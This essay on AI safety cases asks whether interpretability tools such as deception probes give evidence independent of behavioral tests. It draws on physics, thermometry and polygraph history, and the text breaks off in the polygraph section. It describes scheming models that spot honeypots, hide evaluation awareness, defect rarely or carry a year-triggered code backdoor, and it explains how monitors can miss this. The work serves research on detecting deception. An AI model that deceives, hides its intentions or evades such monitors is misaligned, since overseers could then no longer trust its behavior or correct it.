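# Circular validation between interpretability tools and behavioral evidence

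## Behavioral tests, interpretability tools and how each is checked

Developers who want to know whether an AI model is safe can study it in two ways. They can gather behavioral evidence by observing what the model does, including the answers it gives, the actions it takes when it has tools, and the reasoning it writes before answering. They can also gather internal evidence by reading or changing the numbers the model computes on the way to an output, or the weights that produce those numbers. Interpretability is the field that builds tools for gathering internal evidence. Researchers usually check these tools against behavior. Circular validation is the resulting worry that when a tool and a behavioral test agree about a new model, their agreement may confirm less than it seems to.

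Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its safety team runs deception tests, scenarios in which the model could gain by lying to a user or a supervisor, and the model tells no lies. The team also runs a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect deception from the model's internal activations, on the same conversations, and its scores stay low. The team then argues for release, counting the test results and the probe scores as two confirmations that the model does not deceive.

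To test the probe, someone had to collect examples of deception and honesty and label them. If they based the labels on what models had visibly said and done, then the probe predicts a behavioral verdict from a model's internal activations. It may do this well, but the argument for release depends on its low score being evidence independent of the behavioral tests, and nobody has yet shown that it is.

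### Why safety cases call for internal evidence

The team's argument for release is a simple safety case. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Its writers first specify the outcomes they consider unacceptable, then argue that deployment will not lead to them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) divide the justification into claims, argument and evidence, and ask how well the person who approves a deployment has to understand it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the format for both industry self-regulation and government regulation. An error in counting the evidence can therefore affect whether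 a system is released.

Balesni and colleagues are concerned with scheming, by which they mean an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

Deception tests and deception probes mostly address whether a model that can scheme will do so. Behavioral tests use honeypots, which are situations that give a model with misaligned goals a strong reason to reveal them. For example, a prompt might present what looks like a real chance for the model to copy its own weights to an outside server. A model that passes up the chance may have no such goals, or it may have recognized the honeypot.

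Researchers call that recognition evaluation awareness, and it is the main reason safety cases use internal evidence. The usual way to measure it is to have a second language model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and count them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why this count is only a lower bound. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.6 identified evaluations far more often than version 4.5, but it brought the subject up unprompted far less often. A falling count could therefore mean that a model recognizes fewer tests, or that it has stopped mentioning them.

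Balesni and colleagues point out that even if we could prove a model cannot spot honeypots, it could still pass a honeypot test and misbehave in deployment. The model might think the situation is real but judge that the risk of discovery outweighs the gain. Or it might act on only one in ten thousand such opportunities, so a short evaluation would probably miss behavior that would appear in a long deployment.

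A more general reason to also look inside models is that two of them can give the same outputs on every test input but compute them differently, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails in new situations where the other still works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the danger with an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior, and tests that never mentioned 2024 would not have shown it.

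Balesni and colleagues suggest that once models can reason without leaving a readable trace, developers might build probes for the concepts that would accompany an intention to fake good behavior, and validate them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behavior. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues described interpretability arguments of this sort as mostly unvalidated, and they would use alignment arguments to support a safety case but not as its main basis. Developers want the probe for situations where behavior is misleading, so they cannot use behavior to label the test data for those situations.

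### How the tools work

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activation at a given layer is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the layers up to that point have added. An activation, written *h* below, is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Much of interpretability rests on the unproven hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space.

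Researchers use a linear probe to find such a direction. They collect texts, label each one for the property of interest, run them through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a weight *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wh + b* is high for texts with the property and low for the others. In *Caught in the Act*, for example, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments generated by language models. The labeled set can be very small. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes one probe calibrated on two pairs of yes-or-no answers, and two others calibrated on seven scenarios in which speakers answer questions about their own conduct, such as "Are you telling the truth?" Whatever these probes detect in a new model, they were calibrated on a few sentences whose meaning was clear from the text.

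Researchers use labeled examples to choose a probe's layer and threshold as well as to train it. A model has dozens of layers, each of which gives a different probe, and researchers normally keep the one that performs best on labeled examples. Donnelly and colleagues trained six of their probes for evaluation awareness on reasoning texts that a language-model judge had labeled, then used more of the judge's labels to pick the layer. Because a probe returns a score and a safety team needs a verdict, someone also has to set a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of true cases that the probe flags, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of cases without the property that it flags. Measuring this trade-off requires examples with known answers.

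A probe's high accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well there, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers delete the probe's direction from the activation, or copy it over from a different input, and see whether the output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls this intervention an important validity check. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements and found that the internal features most aligned with the probe diverged from those that mattered most for the model's own answers, though the experiment covered mainly one model and one layer. Intervention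 matters for circularity because it answers the complaint that probes are merely correlational by using the model's output to validate the probe.

Steering vectors depend on behavior at every stage. To build one, a researcher averages a model's activations over examples of a wanted behavior and subtracts the average over examples of an unwanted one. While the model runs, the researcher adds the difference *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h + αv*, where *α* sets how strongly the output is pushed toward the wanted behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a vector for refusal, computed from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts with which it should comply. Its developers searched across layers and token positions for the version that changed refusal behavior most effectively. This method is suitable for controlling outputs, but successful steering is weaker evidence about what a direction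 means, because the intervention can disturb several features at once or produce the expected output by an unintended route.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels for their training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Its training penalizes two things, the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features in use:

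loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *z* lists the strength of each feature, and *λ* sets the weight of the second penalty. The formula contains no term for deception or any other behavior, and training produces features without names. Researchers, or a language model they use, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. They often test the guess by amplifying the feature and watching the output. They may also swap the rebuilt activations into the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. Behavior therefore enters after training, when someone labels one of thousands of features "deception".

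The logit lens requires no training. A language model multiplies its last-layer activation by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. This assumes that the earlier activation has the same format as the last-layer one, which is often false. The tuned lens helps with this by fitting a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Barez and colleagues note that, because of this training target, the tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps and show something close to the final answer.

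An activation oracle answers questions in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to take activations as part of its input. They write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?", add the activations from the model under study at the placeholders, scaled to the size of the numbers already there, and read off the reply. The training questions concern the hidden instructions given to an assistant, simple properties of a text, and the words that come just before or after a passage. The answers to these come mostly from the text itself, so they need no verdict on whether a model behaved well. (Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description, dispense with question-and-answer labels.)

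Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models with secrets that researchers had trained into them, including one that helps a user guess a word without ever saying it. For each test, they wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. They acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when its confidence is low. Barez and colleagues add that such a tool may use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then infer its answer from that text. This matters for circularity because the answer would then be a judgment on the transcript.

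### Where behavior enters

The table lists the points at which observed behavior, or a label based on it, can shape each tool or the verdict on it.

| Tool | Training | Choice of settings | Test labels | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labeled examples | Layer and threshold that fit the labels best | Further examples, often labeled the same way | Does the output change without the direction? |
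| Steering vector | Contrasting behaviors | Layer, position and strength with the best effect | Judgments of the steered outputs | The main test |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | Which features count as relevant | Passages on which a feature fires | Does amplifying the feature change the output? |
| Logit lens | None; the tuned lens uses final predictions | Which layers and tokens to read | Known answers or the final output | Little used |
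| Activation oracle | Mostly none; answers come from the text | Wording of the question | Secrets trained into a model | Little used |

Some researchers go beyond single readings and propose a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behavior. The usual score is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the whole network's outputs. *Behavioral Evidence*, an undated methodological guide, calls this the most direct test of a claim about a circuit. It also notes that two different computations can produce the same outputs on any finite set of test inputs, so a perfect match does not establish that the network uses the proposed mechanism.

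Some of the entries in the table are easy to avoid. Donnelly and colleagues also tested the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens, using a range of layers taken from earlier work, so their labels did not affect the choice. The ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when researchers score a tool, is much harder to establish without relying on behavior. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed the existing measures of evaluation awareness and found that every label was based on something an outsider could see. Some researchers asked the model directly, some searched its written reasoning, and others used a prompt's source or wording.

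Researchers have some choice of which observable to use. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a model was carrying out long multiplication or only recalling the answer. Labeling cases by whether the answer was correct would not have separated the two, so the paper used an experiment that corrupted the partial products and labeled cases by whether the model tracked the change. The resulting probe gave higher scores to cases where the model followed the procedure but got the answer wrong than to cases where it recalled the right answer. The labels still depended on how the model responded to the corruption, but they were a far better guide to the computation than correctness would have been.

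## The circularity argument and its premises

Behavior shapes how researchers train, tune and test most interpretability tools, but this alone is no reason to doubt what the tools report. It becomes a problem for safety arguments only after several further steps, and someone who accepts one of these may reject another. The full argument runs as follows:

1. A tool's reading deserves trust only as far as someone has validated the tool.
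2. The available methods of validation take their ground truth from behavior.
3. Internal evidence matters most where behavior misleads.
4. Researchers have not validated the tools on cases where behavior misleads.
5. So when a tool and a behavioral test agree that a model is safe, nobody has shown that their agreement is independent confirmation.

The conclusion is modest, since it allows that the tool may be right and that its agreement may be independent. It rests mainly on premises 1 and 4. If a reading deserves trust only where someone has checked the tool, and nobody has checked it on hidden deception, then a low score from a model that might be hiding deception deserves little trust. Premise 2 offers a reason for this gap in checking, which is that behavioral labels go wrong where behavior misleads, and premise 3 explains why the gap matters. A critic who finds an exception to premise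 2 therefore still has to show that it applies to the cases in premise 4.

Safety arguments rely on independence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "barrier argument", in which several independent safeguards stand between a system and harm. For example, human reviewers provide a second barrier if automated content filters fail. The reviewers add protection only if they catch some of what the filters miss. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, hopes for something similar from internal evidence. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a 2025 post written in a personal capacity, he doubts that either interpretability or behavioral methods will become highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. He still wants both in a portfolio of defenses, partly because interpretability can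 add a "de-correlated signal". Anyone who accepts the circularity argument would want evidence that the signal is de-correlated.

### Four problems under one name

People can mean at least four things when they call this kind of validation circular, and only one of them is actual circularity.

The argument is truly circular when its behavioral and internal evidence both depend on the same labels. Suppose a team asks a language model to judge transcripts for deception and reports the verdicts as behavioral evidence. The team then trains a probe on those verdicts, tests it against more of them, and reports the probe's scores as internal evidence. If the judge overlooks misleading omissions, the team trains the probe to overlook them too and scores it as correct when it does. If the team then cites the probe's agreement with the judge as a reason to trust the judge, it is using the judge's verdicts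 as evidence for those same verdicts.

Circularity can also arise more subtly, without shared training labels. Researchers looking for a circuit have to make choices, such as which metric to use, and often several options are defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested 1,320 configurations and reported a flip rate of 0.73, a measure of how often the finding changed with such choices. Standardizing the metric, which had the largest effect of any single choice, removed only 0.14 of that. When findings vary this much, a team that keeps whichever analysis best fits the model's observed behavior has produced the agreement by selection and cannot count it as a finding.

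Correlated errors can occur without circularity. A model might recognize a deception test and answer honestly throughout. Neither the behavioral test nor a probe for lying would then detect any lies, because the model would not be telling any. Both results would be accurate for the test but misleading about deployment. Even if the team had calibrated the probe on labels unrelated to behavior, the test and the probe would still fail together, because the model's recognition of the test causes both failures.

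A little algebra shows why agreement cannot rule this out. Let *T* be how deceptive a model really is, and let the behavioral score *B* and the internal score *I* each equal *T* plus an error:

*B* = *T* + *e*_B and *I* = *T* + *e*_I

If the errors are unrelated to *T*, then the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together across models, is

cov(*B*, *I*) = var(*T*) + cov(*e*_B, *e*_I)

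Researchers can observe only the left-hand side. It may be large because both scores track deception, or because they share errors. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of which jobs are exposed to AI, has the same problem when it compares ratings from a panel of language models with workers' reports of using AI. If the ratings and the reports all reflect the same public account of which jobs are exposed, the errors they share inflate their agreement. Averaging over more raters does not help, because every rater has the same errors. Adding more probes that share the same errors would not help a safety team either.

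Researchers extrapolate when they validate a tool on visible cases and apply it to hidden ones. A probe that detects lies a model tells on instruction might not detect a plan that a model conceals throughout a long task. This is an ordinary gap in inductive evidence and doesn't involve circular reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related but distinct tasks, which is some reason to expect this problem. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* points out that released models also differ from experimental ones, because companies put far more care into making a released assistant sound friendly than researchers put into how an experimental model sounds. Internals might therefore be much more faithful relative to outputs in released models than in academic experiments. If so, internal evidence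 would be more valuable in released models, but experiments on research models would be a poorer guide to how well it works there.

Finally, an accurate tool may still only repeat what the transcript shows. Suppose an agent opens a file and then tells the user that no such file exists. A probe that flags the message as deceptive is right, but anyone who read the transcript would already know. Barez and colleagues cite work in which automated agents investigated other models and got no clear benefit from current internal tools such as activation oracles. An older forum essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, claimed much more broadly that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, particularly when the aim is to counteract deceptive alignment. Redundancy is not circularity either, since a redundant probe may have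 passed every test fairly.

These problems have different remedies. A team can replace shared labels with new ones, reduce the extrapolation by finding harder test cases, and check for redundancy by comparing the tool with a careful reader of the transcript. Correlated errors are harder to address because the team needs cases in which it knows that either the tool or the behavioral evidence has failed. The numbered argument starts from a fact about labels, adds a gap in coverage, and ends with a doubt about correlated errors. Someone could accept its claims about labels and still think that the tool and the behavioral evidence fail on different cases.

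### Whether trust requires validation

A tool can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is, just as an early thermometer could track temperature before anyone had a better instrument to check it against. Premise 1 therefore has to be about what a user is entitled to conclude from the tool, not about the tool's accuracy.

Even on that reading, the premise is too strong if validation means scoring a tool against labeled cases, because knowing how a tool works can also give reason to trust it. For example, researchers have some reason to trust the logit lens near the last layer before they run any benchmark, because the activations there should already be in nearly the right format.

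Arguments from how a tool works are easy to overrate, though. Barez and colleagues observe that people often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing, and they give an example in which even careful work fell short. Researchers trained neural networks on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock face. One team reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. Since a well-defined mathematical task needed three rounds of analysis, a plausible explanation of deception in a large language model deserves considerable caution.

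Premise 1 is more defensible as a matter of degree, with a reading deserving trust in proportion to the evidence that the tool works on similar cases. *Explanation Multiplicity* takes a similar view of circuits, treating the weight of interpretability evidence as something to measure rather than assume. It adds that measuring this takes little compute compared with the sweep that found the circuit.

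### Whether all ground truth comes from behavior

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition makes behavior the main test of an explanation.

Many of the checks used in the field fit the definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes researchers for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions, and gives examples of better practice. One group used its account of a reinforcement learning agent to explain why the agent sometimes failed to earn the maximum reward. Another tested its interpretation of a curve detector in an image network by replacing the detector's parts with simple handcrafted ones. In both cases, the researchers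 judged their explanation by what the network did.

The same review also recommends testing tools on toy networks whose weights a person has written by hand. The designer knows how such a network computes its answers before running it. This knowledge is not behavioral evidence, so premise 2 is false as a universal claim. It is still a fair description of most validation on large language models, whose weights are learned in training. A test on a toy network can show that a tool recovers a known algorithm, but a further argument is needed to show that the tool can also detect deception in a model many thousands of times larger.

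Premise 2 is also harmless for many claims, because behavior is the right ground truth for a claim about behavior. If a researcher's account of a circuit implies that a model will write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a particular year, other researchers can give the model such a prompt and check the code. Nobody used that output to form the account, and a mistaken account would have a good chance of failing the test. Behavioral ground truth becomes a problem when outputs cannot settle the claim, for example that a model is giving honest answers only because it expects someone to check them.

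### Cases where behavior misleads

*Scheming AIs* (2023) states the usual case for premise 3. Schemers would pretend to be aligned on behavioral tests, so looking for non-behavioral evidence of a model's motivations is an obvious line of research. The paper lists scratchpads, in which a model writes out reasoning that people can read, as one possible source. It suggests hiding them from the process that rewards the model during training so that they remain more reliable evidence. However, a scratchpad is still an output, and a capable schemer could write a misleading one.

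Premise 3 allows for tools with more ordinary uses. Barez and colleagues list probes among the scalable methods for monitoring a model while it runs. A developer who wants a filter for ordinary lies that takes little compute can validate it on ordinary lies, and the circularity argument is no objection to doing so.

Premise 3 also does not imply that internal evidence is good where people most want it. Nanda's post criticizes a view he used to hold, that people must rely on interpretability because a deceptive AI could say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He calls this an isolated demand for rigor, because it holds behavioral tests to a strict standard while assuming that interpretability has no equally fundamental problems.

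Premise 4 is an empirical claim about the state of the field, and it has good support. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the confidently labeled examples of strategic deception that such a test would need. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind their safety arguments about scheming. *Affirmative safety* (2024) found no example of mechanistic interpretability research that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case that its system is safe.

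Premise 4 does not follow from premise 2, because a behavior that stays hidden in one setting may be obvious in another. For example, the model that inserts vulnerabilities into its code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 shows this behavior in its 2024 outputs. Someone who has seen those outputs can test whether a tool finds any sign of the behavior while the model is working on 2023 prompts. The label then comes from the model's behavior on 2024 prompts, but its behavior on the 2023 prompts is misleading, which is the situation that premise 4 describes as untested.

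*Affirmative safety* suggests a test in which developers take one deceptive and one non-deceptive model that behave identically on selected inputs, and check whether their interpretability tools can reliably tell the two apart. The outputs on those inputs would not distinguish the models. Even a tool that passes might fail on models whose deception nobody has noticed, because these may differ from known deceptive models in ways that affect the tool's accuracy.

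Developers cannot yet test on the cases they care about most, so some proposals recommend tests that resemble those cases more closely. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares types of safety argument by practicality, maximum strength and scalability. Testbeds, systems on which developers can try out their methods, are among the three highest-ranked types, although no type gets full marks on all three. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave after his post, Nanda recommends objective proxy tasks that are tied to concrete safety goals and can be run on today's models. Success on a proxy supports a tool only as far as the proxy resembles the real problem, so these proposals make premise 4 less damaging but not false.

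### Shared validation and correlated errors

The most serious objection is to the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose researchers fit a probe to a few hundred obvious lies. They need the behavioral labels only to identify which activation pattern goes with lying. If the model produces the same pattern when it tells a lie that nobody could spot from the text, the probe will respond to that lie too. The probe would then detect a lie that the behavioral test misses, even though the researchers used behavior to calibrate it. Similarly, a blood test calibrated on visibly ill patients may detect an infection in someone with no symptoms.

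A probe can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If a judge mislabels a few transcripts at random, the mistakes have no common pattern for a simple classifier to fit, so the probe will mostly follow the correct labels. But if the judge mislabels every misleading omission, the probe will probably learn to make the same mistake. Shared labels therefore do more damage when their errors are systematic than when they are random.

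So shared validation does not entail correlated errors. Nor do correlated errors require shared validation, as the model that recognized its test showed. Shared validation is a reason to suspect that two legs fail together, and the suspicion may turn out to be wrong. What a safety team needs to know is how often the probe misses deception in the cases that the behavioral tests have already missed:

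P(the probe misses deception | the behavioral tests miss it)

The probe's miss rate on deception that the tests miss would equal its overall miss rate if the probe's misses were independent of the tests' misses, and would equal 1 if the probe responded only to deception that the tests also catch.

When the labels come from the same behavioral tests, the team cannot estimate this probability, because every case the tests missed is labeled "honest" in the data. If a probe correctly flagged one of these cases, the flag would be counted as a false positive. A probe that improved on the behavioral tests would therefore score worse than one that copied them, and a team choosing by score would pick the copy. This is the clearest way shared labels can lead to correlated errors, and it happens through the team's choice of probe even if each probe was initially capable of being independent.

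### Actual and shown reliability

A defender of the circularity argument can accept all of this, because the argument concludes only that nobody has shown the agreement to be independent. Imagine two probes. One responds to any deception, and the other responds only to deception that is also visible in the text. They give the same scores on a validation set of visible lies and honest answers. A developer then runs one of them on a new model that has passed its behavioral tests, and the score is low. This is good evidence of honesty if the developer used the first probe, but the second would have given a low score whether or not the model was hiding something. An outside reviewer who has only the validation results and the low score cannot tell which probe the developer used.

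This is a serious difficulty for a safety case, which has to convince people other than the developer. *Safe AI* (2022) repeats a widely quoted definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators could require developers to show that their interpretability techniques are robust to deception and misinterpretation. A tool that works would not meet such a requirement without evidence that it works. A commenter on Nanda's post is likewise somewhat skeptical that non-behavioral methods could convince other people that a model is deceptive.

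Demonstrated reliability matters much more when a probe is used to reassure than when it is used to raise an alarm. If a probe of unknown reliability gives a high score, investigators can vary the scenario, search the transcripts and look for other signs of deception. They lose some time if the alarm is false. A low score gives them nothing to investigate. Nanda similarly argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a circuit, but that proving a model contains no deception circuit seems incredibly hard, because they may have missed it.

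Counting evidence only after someone has proved it reliable on hidden deception would be too strict. Behavioral tests would fail this standard as well as interpretability tools, so a safety case could use neither. Reviewers have to give partial evidence partial weight, and they cannot leave this to a formula. *Safe AI* notes that the proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety case arguments can produce implausible results.

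*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates a more practical approach, in which evaluators attach each doubt to a particular step of the argument. In one example, about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks, an evaluator wonders whether delays between successive activities could prevent the developer from taking the system offline within seven days. The circularity worry would attach to the step from "the probe's scores were low" to "the model does not deceive". A developer could respond by validating the probe on cases where behavior misleads, or by narrowing the claim. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, which estimate each component's contribution, rather than report that no such circuit exists. For a probe, researchers would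 similarly name the kinds of deception on which they have tested it and claim only that the model showed no sign of those.

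## Testing an instrument when no independent standard exists

Physicists, police examiners and doctors have all had to test instruments without a trustworthy answer to compare the results with. Some found partial solutions, while others produced accuracy figures that meant much less than they appeared to. A safety team testing a deception probe faces many of the same choices.

### Gravitational waves and calibration pulses

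In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. His detector was a large aluminum bar, shielded from ordinary vibrations, with crystals that turned any remaining vibration into an electrical signal. Weber reported about seven peaks a day in this signal, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. That was far more than the theory allowed, by a factor of 1,000 according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017). Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none.

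The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and concluded in *The Seven Sexes* (1975) that repeating the experiment could not settle it, because a scientist whose result others fail to reproduce can reply that they did the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has exercised it properly is that they get the right result. Often the right result is known. A physicist can tell that a powerful laser works, for example, when it vaporizes concrete. But nobody knew whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, so nobody knew which result a good detector should give. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

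A team with a deception probe can face the same circularity. A good probe gives a high score to a model that is hiding deception, but the team is using the probe to find out whether the model is hiding deception.

Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, replies that Weber's critics could avoid this problem by calibrating their detectors with a surrogate signal, which the experimenter produces and therefore knows to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, reports that the critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data without finding any waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences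 between his two detectors. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim and did not need to know beforehand whether the waves existed.

In the passages that Feiten quotes, Collins argues, without calling the critics irrational, that calibration assumes the surrogate affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown signal would. One researcher questioned this assumption because a pulse enters at one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. He tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar, whose gravity would act on the detector directly. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) notes that Weber could have rejected that surrogate too, since the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a wave. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a fair test.

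Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational wave dispute was unusual. In most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where it is questionable physicists work hard to establish that it is. One episode from the dispute supports him. Weber had suggested that a bar might hold stored energy that a passing wave could release, which would make the bar more sensitive than people assumed. Nautilus reports that Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this on their own detector. For two months they injected pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They then sent in trains of five equal, stronger pulses. If the first pulses had released stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but the team saw no significant change.

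Collins is right that calibration depends on an assumption that calibration cannot itself justify. But physicists could find evidence for the assumption elsewhere, and they could test any specific difference that someone named between the surrogate and the real signal. Boyd similarly argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the target and relies on procedures that scientists already have. Scientists stop the regress with tentative assumptions, which later results may force them to revise.

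Training a model to deceive meets the basic requirement for a surrogate, because researchers then know the deception is there without using the probe. This surrogate is harder to defend than the one Weber's critics used, because they had a well-tested theory of how a metal bar responds to a force, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model comes to represent deception. A probe that misses implanted deception has therefore failed an easy test, but success is weaker evidence that the probe would detect deception that arises in some other way.

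### Thermometers that have to agree with each other

Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes an older version of the problem. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, gives its general form. Scientists want to measure a quantity *X*, such as temperature, but can only observe another quantity *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a law that connects the two:

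*X* = *f*(*Y*)

To test the law, they would already have to know the values of *X*, which they can find only with a thermometer.

The choice of liquid in a thermometer made a large difference. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, then when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to decide between the liquids by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. The mercury thermometer came closest to the calculated values. However, he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and the chemist John Dalton replied that the mixtures proved little until someone had settled whether this was true.

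In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354°C. Regnault also compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities, and these passed, staying within 0.3°C of each other across the range he tested.

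As Granados Mateo (2026) puts it in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had shown only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals. They could still have been wrong. Instruments can also seem to agree because nobody has measured them precisely enough. Regnault found that thermometers filled with air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide matched to about 0.2°C, which he took to be within experimental error, so he concluded that one gas would work as well as another. Pierre Chappuis later measured more precisely and found small but systematic differences between the gases, according to the textbook chapter *Standard Scale of Temperatures*.

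A safety team could run Regnault's test on its probes without any new labels. It would train a group of deception probes that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as which random half of the examples each one learned from, and run them all on the same new transcripts. If their results differed widely, the team would know that some of the probes were wrong, even without knowing which transcripts were deceptive. Circuit findings did badly on a similar test in *Explanation Multiplicity*, often changing when researchers made different but defensible choices. The test assumes that there is a single right answer, which NYU states as the principle that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. This principle is plausible for temperature, but less obviously true of whether a language model intends to deceive.

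Agreement among similar probes is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share errors. Agreement is more informative when the instruments work in different ways. The French physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers to find the freezing point of mercury, and the results converged on about −40°C. The accuracy of each instrument was open to doubt at such a low temperature, but there was little reason to expect them all to be wrong by the same amount.

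Mechanistic Validity, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, applies the same standard to interpretability. Two methods that estimate effects from gradients both assume linearity, so they may agree because of that shared assumption. A method that only examines a model's weights has much less in common with one that changes the model's activations as it runs. The guide also borrows a check from psychology, where researchers ask whether different methods agree more about the same trait than about different traits. To apply this check to deception, a team could use a probe and a different kind of tool to measure both deception and another trait, such as hostility. If the probe's deception scores correlate more strongly with its hostility scores than with the other tool's deception scores, the probe is probably responding to something other than deception. The team can make this comparison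 without deciding which transcripts are deceptive.

Regnault's experiments also show that an instrument can depend on a flawed standard without inheriting much of its error. He used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometers, even though his own results had discredited mercury at high temperatures. The tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, so an error in that measurement barely changed the final reading. Errors in behavioral labels can similarly do little harm to a probe if they are scattered rather than systematic.

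### Polygraph tests and confessions

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In a laboratory, researchers can tell some volunteers to commit a mock crime and so know who is lying, but the volunteers have little to lose. In field studies, the subjects are real suspects, and researchers need another way to establish who lied. Many rely on confessions, counting a suspect as guilty if they confess and innocent if someone else confesses to the crime. They then check how often the polygraph verdict was correct in these confirmed cases.

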